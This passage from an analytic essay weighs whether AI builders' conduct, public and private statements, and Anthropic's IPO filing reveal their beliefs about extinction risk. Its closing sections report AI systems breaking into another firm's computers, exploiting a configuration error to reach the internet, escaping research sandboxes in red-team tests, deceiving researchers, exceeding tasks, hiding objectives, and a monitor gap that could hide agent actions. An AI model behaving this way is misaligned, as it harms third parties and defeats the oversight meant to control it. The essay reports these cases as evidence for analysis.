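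Human extinction fits both conditions, since leaving a company doesn't protect an engineer from a catastrophe it causes. But this is a model's prediction, and not all staff at AI companies are in denial. Evan Hubinger, for example, has stayed at Anthropic while publicly warning about extinction.

### Experiments that assigned people a side

To show that a role changes beliefs, researchers have to assign the roles themselves. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of people read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before bargaining over a settlement, each privately guessed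 how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a dollar for coming within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560.

Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which people read testimony from a legal dispute, predicted the outcome, and tried to settle from an assigned side. Those who knew their side before reading made widely different predictions and often failed to settle, while those who learned it after making their predictions disagreed far less. Both groups had the same incentive to win, but only the first knew while reading which facts they would want to be important. Someone who first studies AI risk as an employee of an AI company is in the first group's less favorable position.

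In a follow-up, *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students, who all knew their roles from the start. In the ordinary version, the motorcyclists expected the judge to award $21,783 more than the drivers did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their predictions differed by $4,676, too small a gap to distinguish from zero in a group of that size, and only 4% of these pairs failed to settle.

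Merely warning people about the bias didn't help. In earlier work by the same researchers, people who heard about it expected their opponent to have it but thought they were immune themselves. An AI executive who says she is aware of her conflict of interest has therefore not shown that she has overcome it.

The subjects may have been only posturing, and *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception* explains why this is hard to rule out. People make stronger self-serving claims when they are distracted and less able to manage the impression they make. This suggests that they believe the claims, but they could also have learned to talk up their own side out of a habit that takes effort to suppress. The subjects were rewarded for accurate guesses, which counts against posturing, though the reward was only a dollar. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe another experiment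 in which the participants knew that the judge had already decided the case. They had nobody left to persuade, but their own verdicts still leaned toward the side they had played.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and one statistical analysis favored the hypothesis that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success. The smaller difference is a reason not to treat a figure like the 70% in the earlier calculation as an estimate. But AI builders spend years in their role with fortunes at stake, while these subjects spent about an hour with a few dollars at stake, and laboratory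 experiments can't measure how the bias grows under the builders' conditions.

Debating competitions are a little closer to the builders' situation. The organizers assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion, and the debaters are experienced and badly want to win. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found that debaters became more confident in their assigned side and that their beliefs about relevant facts moved toward it, even though they were paid for accurate answers and had learned their side only shortly before. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

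These debaters knew they would have argued the opposite if the draw had gone the other way. A spokesman for an AI company has no such reminder. The company may also ask the same people to argue that its systems are safe and to judge whether they are. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes this problem in accounting. An auditor who has just told a client how much she can improve its chances of success will have the reasons for expecting success fresh in her mind when she reports on whether the client is likely to survive.

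### Why extinction offers no correction

If a carmaker convinces itself that a faulty brake is safe, it eventually learns otherwise when drivers crash. The company pays, and its engineers become less sure of themselves. If they don't, the company may go bankrupt and leave the market to more careful carmakers.

Even this kind of learning is slow. Babcock and colleagues doubt that litigants would often learn of their own bias, because litigants would have to go to court repeatedly and do worse than they expected, and would probably blame unfair judges first. A builder who is wrong about extinction doesn't get even one such lesson. If one builder puts the chance that her next system will kill everyone at 1% and another puts it at 30%, both can truthfully say, the day before they switch their systems on, that no system of theirs has ever killed everyone. The market can't have weeded out the more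 reckless of them either, since her mistake hasn't yet caused any losses.

Smaller accidents could serve as warnings if builders took them seriously. Bénabou and Tirole quote investigators of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters, who found that NASA's staff had come to regard worsening faults as normal. The staff's experience worked like "an elastic waistband, expanding to hold larger deviations". If AI builders also come to see incidents as normal, a long series of them could make everyone feel more experienced without making them more worried.

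Defenders of the insider argument can fairly reply that builders and their families would die too, and that nothing should make people more careful about the truth. In Kunda's review, people who have a reason to be accurate and no preferred answer think harder and show less bias on many tasks. But she suspects that when people also want a particular answer, a strong reason to be accurate may increase the bias, because they work harder to justify that answer. Nobody had properly tested this as of her 1990 review. The debaters' beliefs show at least that larger rewards for accuracy don't always remove the bias, though those rewards were far smaller than survival. Fear of death also gives the engineer in the earlier example a practical reason to be right only about the 0.01 percentage points she can change.

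### Which way the incentives point

So far, the incentives have mostly encouraged builders to think that a catastrophe is unlikely. A builder's shares seem to do this, particularly before she can sell them, because a catastrophe would make them worthless. Loyalty probably does too, since it is unpleasant to believe that your friends are endangering everyone. But neither requires her to think that AI is harmless, and her shares become more valuable if AI is enormously powerful and her company can control it.

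According to Kunda, people who freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences tend to change their attitudes to fit their behavior, because they want to keep seeing themselves as decent and sensible. An engineer who has chosen to work at an AI company can protect her self-image by deciding that the risk of catastrophe is small, or that it is large and her company is the one most likely to handle it well.

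AI companies may find it easy to believe that they are more responsible than their rivals. People overrate themselves more on vague qualities than on precise ones, and less when someone else defines the quality. "Responsible" is vague, so each company can define it by what it does best, whether that is publishing research, testing before release, or keeping ahead of a worse competitor.

The distortion then wouldn't appear in her risk estimate. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if her company leaves the race to its rivals and 15% if it stays in. On those figures she should continue. If the true chance with her company in the race is 25%, she is making the world more dangerous, but an outsider who asked only for her p(doom) would hear an alarming number and might think she was unbiased.

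Some incentives favor alarm. A company that raises money by promising to transform the world has an incentive to believe that it will. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment in which people became more confident about how they had done on an intelligence test when they learned they could earn money by persuading others they had done well. The extra confidence made them more persuasive. If danger is part of what impresses investors, executives could come to believe in the danger in the same way, and their warnings could be sincere even if they also serve as marketing. An executive who wants regulation that would burden smaller rivals may likewise come to believe in the hazards that justify it, and one who recruits idealists by promising to make AI safe may come to share their fears.

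Safety researchers also have incentives, because their jobs, budgets and standing in their field depend on the problem being serious. Hubinger, who leads alignment research, has as much of a stake in his view as a salesman on commission has in his, though that doesn't show that either of them is wrong.

At an AI company, these pressures together most favor the belief that AI is immensely powerful, dangerous in the wrong hands, and safest in the company's own. That belief pleases investors, attracts idealists, supports regulation and lets everyone keep working with a clear conscience. It is close to the view that Jacob Coxon attributes to people at Anthropic. It could still be true, since people sometimes benefit from believing true things. But if someone would believe it whether or not it were true, their belief is little evidence for it.

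A builder's view is weaker evidence about the risk when incentives push her toward it. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be high or low, and half of the builders who would otherwise be calm talk themselves into alarm. The probability that a builder is worried then rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if the risk is high, and from 0.2 to 0.6 if it is low. Learning that she is worried now raises the probability that the risk is high from 50% to only 57%, instead of 75%, while learning that she is calm still lowers it to 33%. If incentives favor calm in some jobs and alarm in others, no single correction works for everyone in the industry.

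### How to tell incentives from selection and knowledge

Lawyers show how hard it is to find out what incentives have done. Spamann (2024), reviewing the research, notes that practicing lawyers make predictions about their own cases that favor their side. This might come from working for a client, but lawyers also choose which side to work for, and may choose the one they already believe in. AI employees choose their employers too, and unlike most lawyers they learn things at work that outsiders can't see. You could separate the three explanations by following the same people over time:

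| If her views differ from outsiders' because of... | When she joins, her estimate... | When she leaves and sells her shares, it... |
|---|---|---|
| who takes the job | stays the same | stays the same |
| what the job rewards | moves toward what suits the company | moves back |
| what she learns there | moves as she sees the evidence | stays where it was |

Departures are a poor test of whether incentives shape what builders believe, because people often leave after they have changed their minds. Coxon did, so leaving can't have caused the change. People who leave may also gain new incentives, such as a job with a rival.

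The dates on which shares vest could help show whether employees' holdings affect their estimates of the risk. A company usually sets these dates in advance, so a change in an employee's view of the risk can't have caused them. If estimates regularly shifted soon after employees became free to sell, their holdings would be a likely cause. Shares handed out by lottery would provide even better evidence. In a similar case, some members of a group of squatters received title to their land effectively at random. Bénabou and Tirole report that the new owners became more favorable to free markets than their neighbors who didn't receive title.

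Another test would compare employees with outside experts who see the same unreleased models and own no shares in the company. If the experts were consistently more worried, evidence from the models couldn't fully explain the employees' calm. The experts would need to have backgrounds similar to the employees' and no fear of losing access if they gave an unwelcome answer. A company could also borrow the method from the lawsuit experiment. It could ask a random half of its staff to write down the strongest reasons to think its next system is dangerous, and then ask everyone for a confidential risk estimate. A large difference between the two halves' estimates would suggest that the staff had been neglecting those reasons.

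Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on an AI company. Existing surveys mostly question different people, once each. Katja Grace's team found matching medians in universities and industry, which is some evidence that industry as a whole doesn't push beliefs strongly in one direction, though opposite pressures could cancel out. Samuel Marks's impression is that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried. That fits poorly with the idea that owning shares makes people calm, since senior staff usually own more of them. It fits well with the idea that the company rewards a belief in great danger, though hiring or knowledge could also explain it.

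## What leaders say in private, in public and under legal liability

Without studies of that kind, outsiders who want to know what builders believe depend largely on what builders say. Builders often risk little by saying things they don't believe, as skeptics point out, but the risk depends on whether an executive is misleading a reporter, a friend, a court or someone about to buy her company's shares.

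### How to weigh a statement

A statement has a likelihood ratio, just as an act does. Five questions help you estimate how much more likely an executive is to say something if she believes it than if she doesn't:

1. Who heard it? She may want money from investors and lenient laws from senators, and each gives her a reason to sound more or less worried than she is.
2. What did it cost her? An engineer who contradicts his employer risks his job, while a chief executive who repeats company policy risks very little.
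3. Did she expect it to become public? People are usually franker when they don't, though executives know that emails leak and that courts can demand them.
4. Could anyone punish her if it was false? A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, and a company that misleads buyers of its shares can lose a lawsuit.
5. What outcome did she mean, and by when? "Catastrophe" can mean a failed power grid or the death of everyone, next year or by 2100.

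A statement made under legal liability can still be nearly worthless as evidence if it is vague. In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong, it can go "quite wrong", according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*. Knowingly misleading Congress is a crime, but someone who feared a wave of fraud could have said this as truthfully as someone who feared extinction. On a podcast the same year, Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Neither remark gives a probability, but the podcast remark is more informative because it is much clearer about the outcome, even though he faced no penalty for exaggerating there.

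Dario Amodei's best-known estimate of AI risk has changed meaning as people have repeated it. Axios quoted him as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives the estimate as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But a really bad outcome need not kill everyone. For example, a dictator could use AI to seize power permanently. If Amodei thinks a third of the bad outcomes would end in extinction, his 25% implies an extinction risk of about 8%. If he thinks nine in ten would, it implies more than 22%. At 8%, he might well be less worried about extinction than his employee Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10% within a decade, even though comparing 25% with 10% suggests the opposite.

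*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who have long questioned environmental alarm, argues that people should examine the supposed path to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind any estimate of its probability. This is good advice for anyone who wants to estimate the risk. But even a builder's guess can help show what she believes, as long as you know what she meant by it.

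### The public record

The journalist Garrison Lovely collected many of the statements in the table below in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 essay for Obsolete. Altman's latest remark, to officials of the G20 countries, comes from Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) compared the present danger with that of three years earlier. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, describes his September 2026 warning.

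| Date | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Elon Musk | AI is "our biggest existential threat" | Astral Codex Ten |
| February 2015 | Altman | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Obsolete |
| June 2015 | Altman | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime | Obsolete |
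| 2016 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Obsolete |
| 2023 | Altman | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Capital Brief |
| April 2023 | Sundar Pichai, Google | The downside is that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing" | Obsolete |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority | Capital Brief |
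| Late 2023 | Altman | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Obsolete |
| April 2024 | Zuckerberg | Nothing the field is working on for the next year is "really in the ballpark" of existential risks | Obsolete |
| July 2025 | Musk | AI will most likely be good, but if not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" | If Anyone Builds It |
| By September 2026 | Amodei | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
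| 2026 | Amodei | "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" | Amodei |
| September 2026 | Altman | Some things will go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people act very fast | Reporter.gr |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Within six to 12 months, AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet | Boston 25 News |

Amodei's 25% is the only numerical probability in the table. Only two statements cover a definite period, Zuckerberg's from 2024 and Amodei's from September 2026, and both periods are a year or less.

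Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The three chief executives signed it voluntarily and could expect reporters to quote it back to them, so it is good evidence that in 2023 they thought extinction was possible, or at least wanted the public to think so. But it committed them to no particular action, and a person could honestly sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. It is also Hassabis's only entry in the table, so the table shows that he was willing to warn of extinction but not how likely he thought it was.

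Leaders of other technology companies sounded much calmer, although they too had fortunes at stake. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said the same year that he was "not at all worried" about AI reaching human level, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI that kills us all "overhyped". When Lovely wrote his essay, Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm who had said explicitly that AI could cause human extinction. Lovely argues that if fear of extinction helped the industry, more of these men would be spreading it.

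The first of the five questions also applies to Huang, Nadella and Bezos, whom a skeptic could cite as experts for the view that there is little to fear. Huang had a reason to sound calm whether or not he was, because a chipmaker's customers and regulators are easier to deal with when they aren't frightened.

### Whether success has made leaders quieter

Lovely noticed that Altman and Amodei changed their emphasis as their companies grew. In 2015 Altman twice linked AI to the end of humanity. By late 2023 he was saying the world was heading for its best era ever. In a September 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence, he didn't mention extinction, and the only harm he specified was disruption to jobs. A month later Amodei published 14,000 words on how wonderful the world could become if AI goes well, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer".

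Anyone can check the statements, but Lovely's explanation for the change is an inference. He thinks investors, lawyers and regulators put pressure on the founders, as Google did on DeepMind after buying it. He also allows that the founders may have changed their minds as they saw how AI was developing. A skeptic can treat Altman's calm as evidence about AI if he learned something reassuring between 2015 and 2024, but not if he learned only what not to say to investors.

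Amodei's later statements count against a simple link between a company's size and its leader's silence. In 2026 he said the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, and he gave his warning about a takeover of the internet in September, weeks before Anthropic filed publicly for an IPO. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites a Reuters report that the IPO could value the company at about $2 trillion. Altman fits Lovely's pattern better, since he warned the G20 officials about cybersecurity, not extinction.

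But two men are too few to establish a pattern. You could test for one by counting how often each leader raised extinction without being asked, across all his public interviews. If Lovely is right about the pressure, these mentions should become rarer after large investments and before important votes on regulation, even when research has produced nothing reassuring.

Amodei has given a reason why a worried leader might speak calmly. In his 2026 essay, he complains that some of the least sensible people once dominated the debate about AI risk, using language that resembled religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. He wants people to discuss the risks soberly and practically. A leader who agreed with him would sound calmer than he felt because he sincerely believed this made people safer.

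Suppose a worried executive sounds calm in 60% of her interviews, and an unworried one in 90%. If you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an executive is worried, hearing one calm interview lowers it to 40%. Now suppose worried executives have learned to guard their words, and sound calm in 85% of interviews. The same interview then lowers the probability only to 49%. If leaders guard their words like this, you learn almost nothing about whether they are worried from hearing them sound calm on television.

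### Reports of private conversations

The best evidence of what leaders say in private is a document they wrote at the time. The next best is testimony under oath from someone with direct knowledge. The weakest is hearsay, which is someone else's unsworn account of what the leader said, often without a name or a date.

In the thread announcing his resignation from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, and that he hears the same people express fear in private (printed in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas, *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*). His claim is hearsay, but he heard the remarks himself, which makes him a better witness than someone repeating gossip. He also had no obvious financial motive, since he gave up his equity to leave (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). But he didn't name the executives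 or quote them, and he may have heard more fear than a cheerful colleague would have, because people tend to confide their fears to someone who shares them.

Several people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly said Coxon was correct. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate" and that Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Employees take a risk when they endorse an attack on their employer, but a smaller one if the chief executive endorses it too.

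Their support makes it hard to argue that Coxon invented Anthropic's fears, but it is weaker evidence for his claim that executives' private views differ from their public ones. The thread had seven posts, and someone could find it broadly accurate without agreeing with the sentence about executives. Amodei's reply also narrowed any gap in his own case, because he said publicly that he mostly agreed with a man who thinks AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Private messages in which the same executives sounded as calm as they did in the press would count against Coxon, as would accounts from colleagues who heard no fear in the same meetings.

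Other reports suggest that the builders' fear is sincere, but not that they say different things in private and in public. Lovely asked an employee of one leading company whether the major founders took extinction seriously. The employee reported discussing it with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and said it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This is anonymous hearsay, and an employee has a reason to defend the founders. In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose wrote of his conversations at Anthropic that "dread was a dominant theme", in a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Roose heard this himself, but from staff talking to a reporter, so it shows what they were willing to say in public.

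The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that chief executives are "desperate" because they expect to build something within a few years that frightens them (transcript at openparliament.ca). He believes they want somebody to step in and defuse the race, but think it can't be done. He conceded that they may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

Krueger has worked in the field since before OpenAI existed, but in this passage he gives his reading of what its leaders feel and doesn't describe any private conversation. His testimony is therefore weaker evidence than Coxon's account of what they say in private, even though a parliament is a more formal setting than X. Some of the leaders' conduct also counts against the claim that they are desperate for someone to intervene. When California considered a bill to impose binding safety rules on AI, Google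 and OpenAI opposed it, according to Lovely. Desperate executives might have been expected to welcome the bill, unless they thought that a law in one state would do nothing to stop the race.

Private talk doesn't always reveal hidden fear. According to Obsolete, several people have reported that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks AI could kill us all and dismisses efforts to prevent this as "sentimental nonsense". If they are right, he sees a serious risk but gives it little weight, so his investments don't show that he thinks AI is safe.

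The journalist Cade Metz tells the other story in a book. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Two years later Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid. He was equally dismissive in private and in public, though the meeting shows that he had a commercial reason to want less talk of danger.

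Court records from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are a possible source of better evidence. An email in which one founder told another how dangerous he thought AI was, written years before anyone expected a judge to read it, would be better evidence than any account above. However, the emails would mostly show what the founders thought in OpenAI's early years, since Musk left the board in 2018. Testimony needs more caution. Witnesses swear to tell the truth, but the parties were arguing about whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose, so Musk had a reason to remember the founders as very frightened. To find out whether someone was hiding his views, you would compare his emails with what he told reporters at about the same time. Emails calmer than the interviews would support the skeptic, while more fearful ones would support Coxon.

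### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, and tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, has 93 pages about risks out of 335, according to Boston 25 News. The filing from SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company and listed its shares in June, has about 38 out of 277.

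Anthropic's warning about extinction is more guarded than the headlines about it. The company refers to concerns that advanced AI systems, if people build and run them without enough safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says this applies particularly if people misuse the systems, turn them into weapons or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company as attributing these concerns to people "both within our organization" and outside it, including researchers and regulators.

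Taken literally, that attribution means only that some people are worried. It would be true even if Hubinger were the only worried person at the company, and whether the risk was 0.1% or 50%. Anthropic could lose a lawsuit over a false statement in the document, but this one can hardly be false, so the threat of a lawsuit gives little reason to treat it as evidence of what the directors believe.

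The law also encourages companies to mention more dangers than they take seriously. Investors who lose money can sue over an important falsehood or omission in a registration statement, and a company that warned them clearly can defend itself much more easily. Investors have far less reason to sue because a company listed one danger too many. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The "criminal offense" mentioned on the filing's cover is claiming that the SEC has approved the shares or checked the prospectus, not making errors in the list of risks.

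In September The State of AI, a website about the industry, observed that Anthropic had been able to talk about extinction at unusually little risk to itself, and that it would soon have to describe the risks in a document that its officers and directors sign. Signing makes it legally risky to deny a danger, but not to mention one. Suppose that a company whose directors take extinction seriously would include the warning with probability 0.99. A company whose directors think it is nonsense, but whose head of alignment research has just said publicly that AI could kill everyone, might include it with probability 0.9, because leaving it out would invite a lawsuit. Seeing the warning would then raise the probability that the directors take extinction seriously from 50% to only 52%.

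Reuters noted that few if any earlier companies had suggested to investors that their product could lead to human extinction. The warning is unusual, but so is having senior employees who say this in public. An assurance in the filing that extinction was very unlikely would have told us more, because the directors would have risked a lawsuit by giving it.

Specific admissions about the company's own work are also more informative. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic said that its models may be able to tell when they are being tested, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the October filing, according to Nolan, it added that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Because a company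 would rather not tell customers such things, and a court could compare them with its internal test results, these admissions are fairly good evidence that Anthropic doesn't think it can rule out serious failures. They don't show how likely it thinks those failures are to kill anyone.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' documents in detail on his blog, thezvi, thinks the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine matter. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

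The wording about extinction supports him. "Concerns have been raised" is weaker than Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly, and the sentence gives no probability or date. Anthropic also presents many of the dangers as threats to its profits. For example, it warns that its models could improve too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and lists the possible results as safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. The September draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but didn't include the company's spending on it.

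Investors who read Anthropic's warnings wouldn't think it was an ordinary software company. The National's *As Anthropic gets set for a stock market listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that a loss of control over powerful AI systems could be "a global security threat of the first order". Anthropic told investors that its future models might resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail, though it didn't claim that Claude does this now. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

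The list is probably long because lawyers want the company to mention every danger, and mildly worded because anyone selling the shares would prefer not to frighten buyers. The easiest way to satisfy both is to mention extinction in bland terms.

The statement with the greatest legal force is also among the mildest, but its legal force doesn't show that it is the one Anthropic believes. A court can punish a company for hiding the results of a safety test, but it would struggle to punish one for failing to mention that its chief executive privately thinks the chance of disaster is 25% and not 5%, because nobody can prove which figure is right. We would expect mild wording both from calm directors and from frightened directors with good legal advice.

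The filing may be more informative about the race. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing better AI systems), and that the company claims its rivals will beat it if it doesn't achieve this. If its leaders believe that, they expect to lose a great deal by stopping, which raises their break-even risk. Because Anthropic can be sued over the filing, the claim supports what builders say about the race, but only modestly, since companies routinely warn investors about competitors.

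### What private fear or calm would do to the skeptic's inference

The insider argument works only if leaders who warn the public about extinction are calmer about it in private. Coxon, Krueger and Lovely's unnamed employee all describe leaders who are at least as frightened as they sound. Zuckerberg seems to have been dismissive both in public and in private, and Page reportedly sees the danger and doesn't mind it, so neither of them fits the argument either.

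This evidence is too thin to show that most leaders are more afraid than they admit. Nearly all of it is hearsay, and the witnesses aren't independent because they move in overlapping circles. Some evidence suggests that leaders are more afraid in private at Anthropic, where several employees have supported Coxon under their own names. The evidence includes almost nothing about how Altman, Hassabis or Musk talk about extinction in private today.

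Better evidence could greatly raise the skeptic's probability of high risk but lower it only slightly. Suppose again that the odds of high risk start out even and that builders are fair judges of it. A skeptic who thinks that worried builders almost always stop has already inferred from a builder's continued work that she is probably calm, and has lowered his probability of high risk to 35%. If he then read her private messages and found that she was calm, he would lower it only to 33%. If he found that she was frightened, he would raise it to 75%, or to 57% if her job had rewarded alarm in the way described earlier.

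Finding that she was frightened would also damage his method, because she would be a worried builder who had carried on. If he found many like her, he could no longer assume that worried builders almost always stop, and he would learn much less from a builder's decision to continue than he had thought. The hearsay he has now should change his estimate far less than private messages would, but it gives him no reason to go below the figure he got from conduct alone.

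## Acts that cost the builder something

Outsiders can rarely check what AI builders say in private, but they can see a company delay a product or a builder give up shares. People don't usually make such sacrifices to express a belief they don't hold. Economists call an act a costly signal if it reveals a belief or quality because someone without it would lose too much by doing the same.

### Why a high price isn't enough

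The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence (1973), who asked in *Job Market Signaling* how an employer can pick out able workers when every applicant claims to be able. In his simplest example, an able worker produces 2 units and a less able one produces 1. Education doesn't make either more productive, but it takes the less able worker twice as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to people with a diploma and 1 to everyone else, and the effort of earning a diploma is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one. Since a diploma raises pay by 1, only the able worker gains by getting one, so the employer can tell them apart.

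The diploma is informative because the two costs differ. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get one and the employer would learn nothing from it, however hard they had all worked. So for anything an AI builder does, you can ask what the builder gave up to do it, and whether someone who thought the risk of catastrophe was low would have done it anyway.

The second question matters more. Suppose, as before, that a builder has a 0.6 probability of being worried if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. Her company's AI agents break into another firm's computers, and she halts training for two weeks. If a worried builder would do this with probability 0.9, and an unworried one who fears lawsuits with probability 0.7, her halt raises the probability that the risk is high only from 50% to 53%.

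Suppose an engineer gives up most of her savings to speak freely about the danger. Perhaps 2% of worried engineers would do that in a year, but only 0.1% of unworried ones. Her sacrifice raises the probability to 72%, close to the 75% you would reach if you knew she was worried. The halt is far weaker evidence, even though it may have cost thousands of times as much.

### What executives do with their own money

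Economists have inferred executives' beliefs from their finances. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, studied the heads of large American companies between 1980 and 1994. These executives held stock options, which let them buy their company's shares at a fixed price for a number of years. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on her company, so once the share price has risen far above the fixed price, she would usually be wise to use her options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere.

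Some executives kept their stock options until the final year before they expired, even though the shares stood at least 40% above the exercise price. Malmendier and Tate took this as a sign of overconfidence. They checked whether these executives knew good news that the market didn't, but on average the executives did no better than if they had exercised the options earlier and put the money in a stock index fund. The same executives also made their companies' investment depend more on the cash in hand, as you would expect of people who thought their shares were too cheap to sell to outsiders.

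The executives' financial choices are a good precedent for inferring beliefs from conduct, because they showed what the executives believed about their companies. They also show the limits of the method, because those beliefs were a poor guide to the share price. The method worked only because the executives would be alive to enjoy the profit if they were right.

### The pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for more evidence that its models would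 behave as intended.

OpenAI also slowed down because it suspected that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model over its hacking ability. But OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra.

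The company says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" but gives no dollar figure. It says monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. That expense continues for as long as the monitoring runs, so it may eventually exceed the cost of the pause.

The pause was brief. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

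OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. OpenAI gave up training time but not its income, because it kept launching products during the pause. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, dates the release of two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, to the week after the pause began.

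During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. Outsiders can't fully judge how thorough the repairs were. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

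In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, writes that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, so the decision delayed the next version by some weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came just days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

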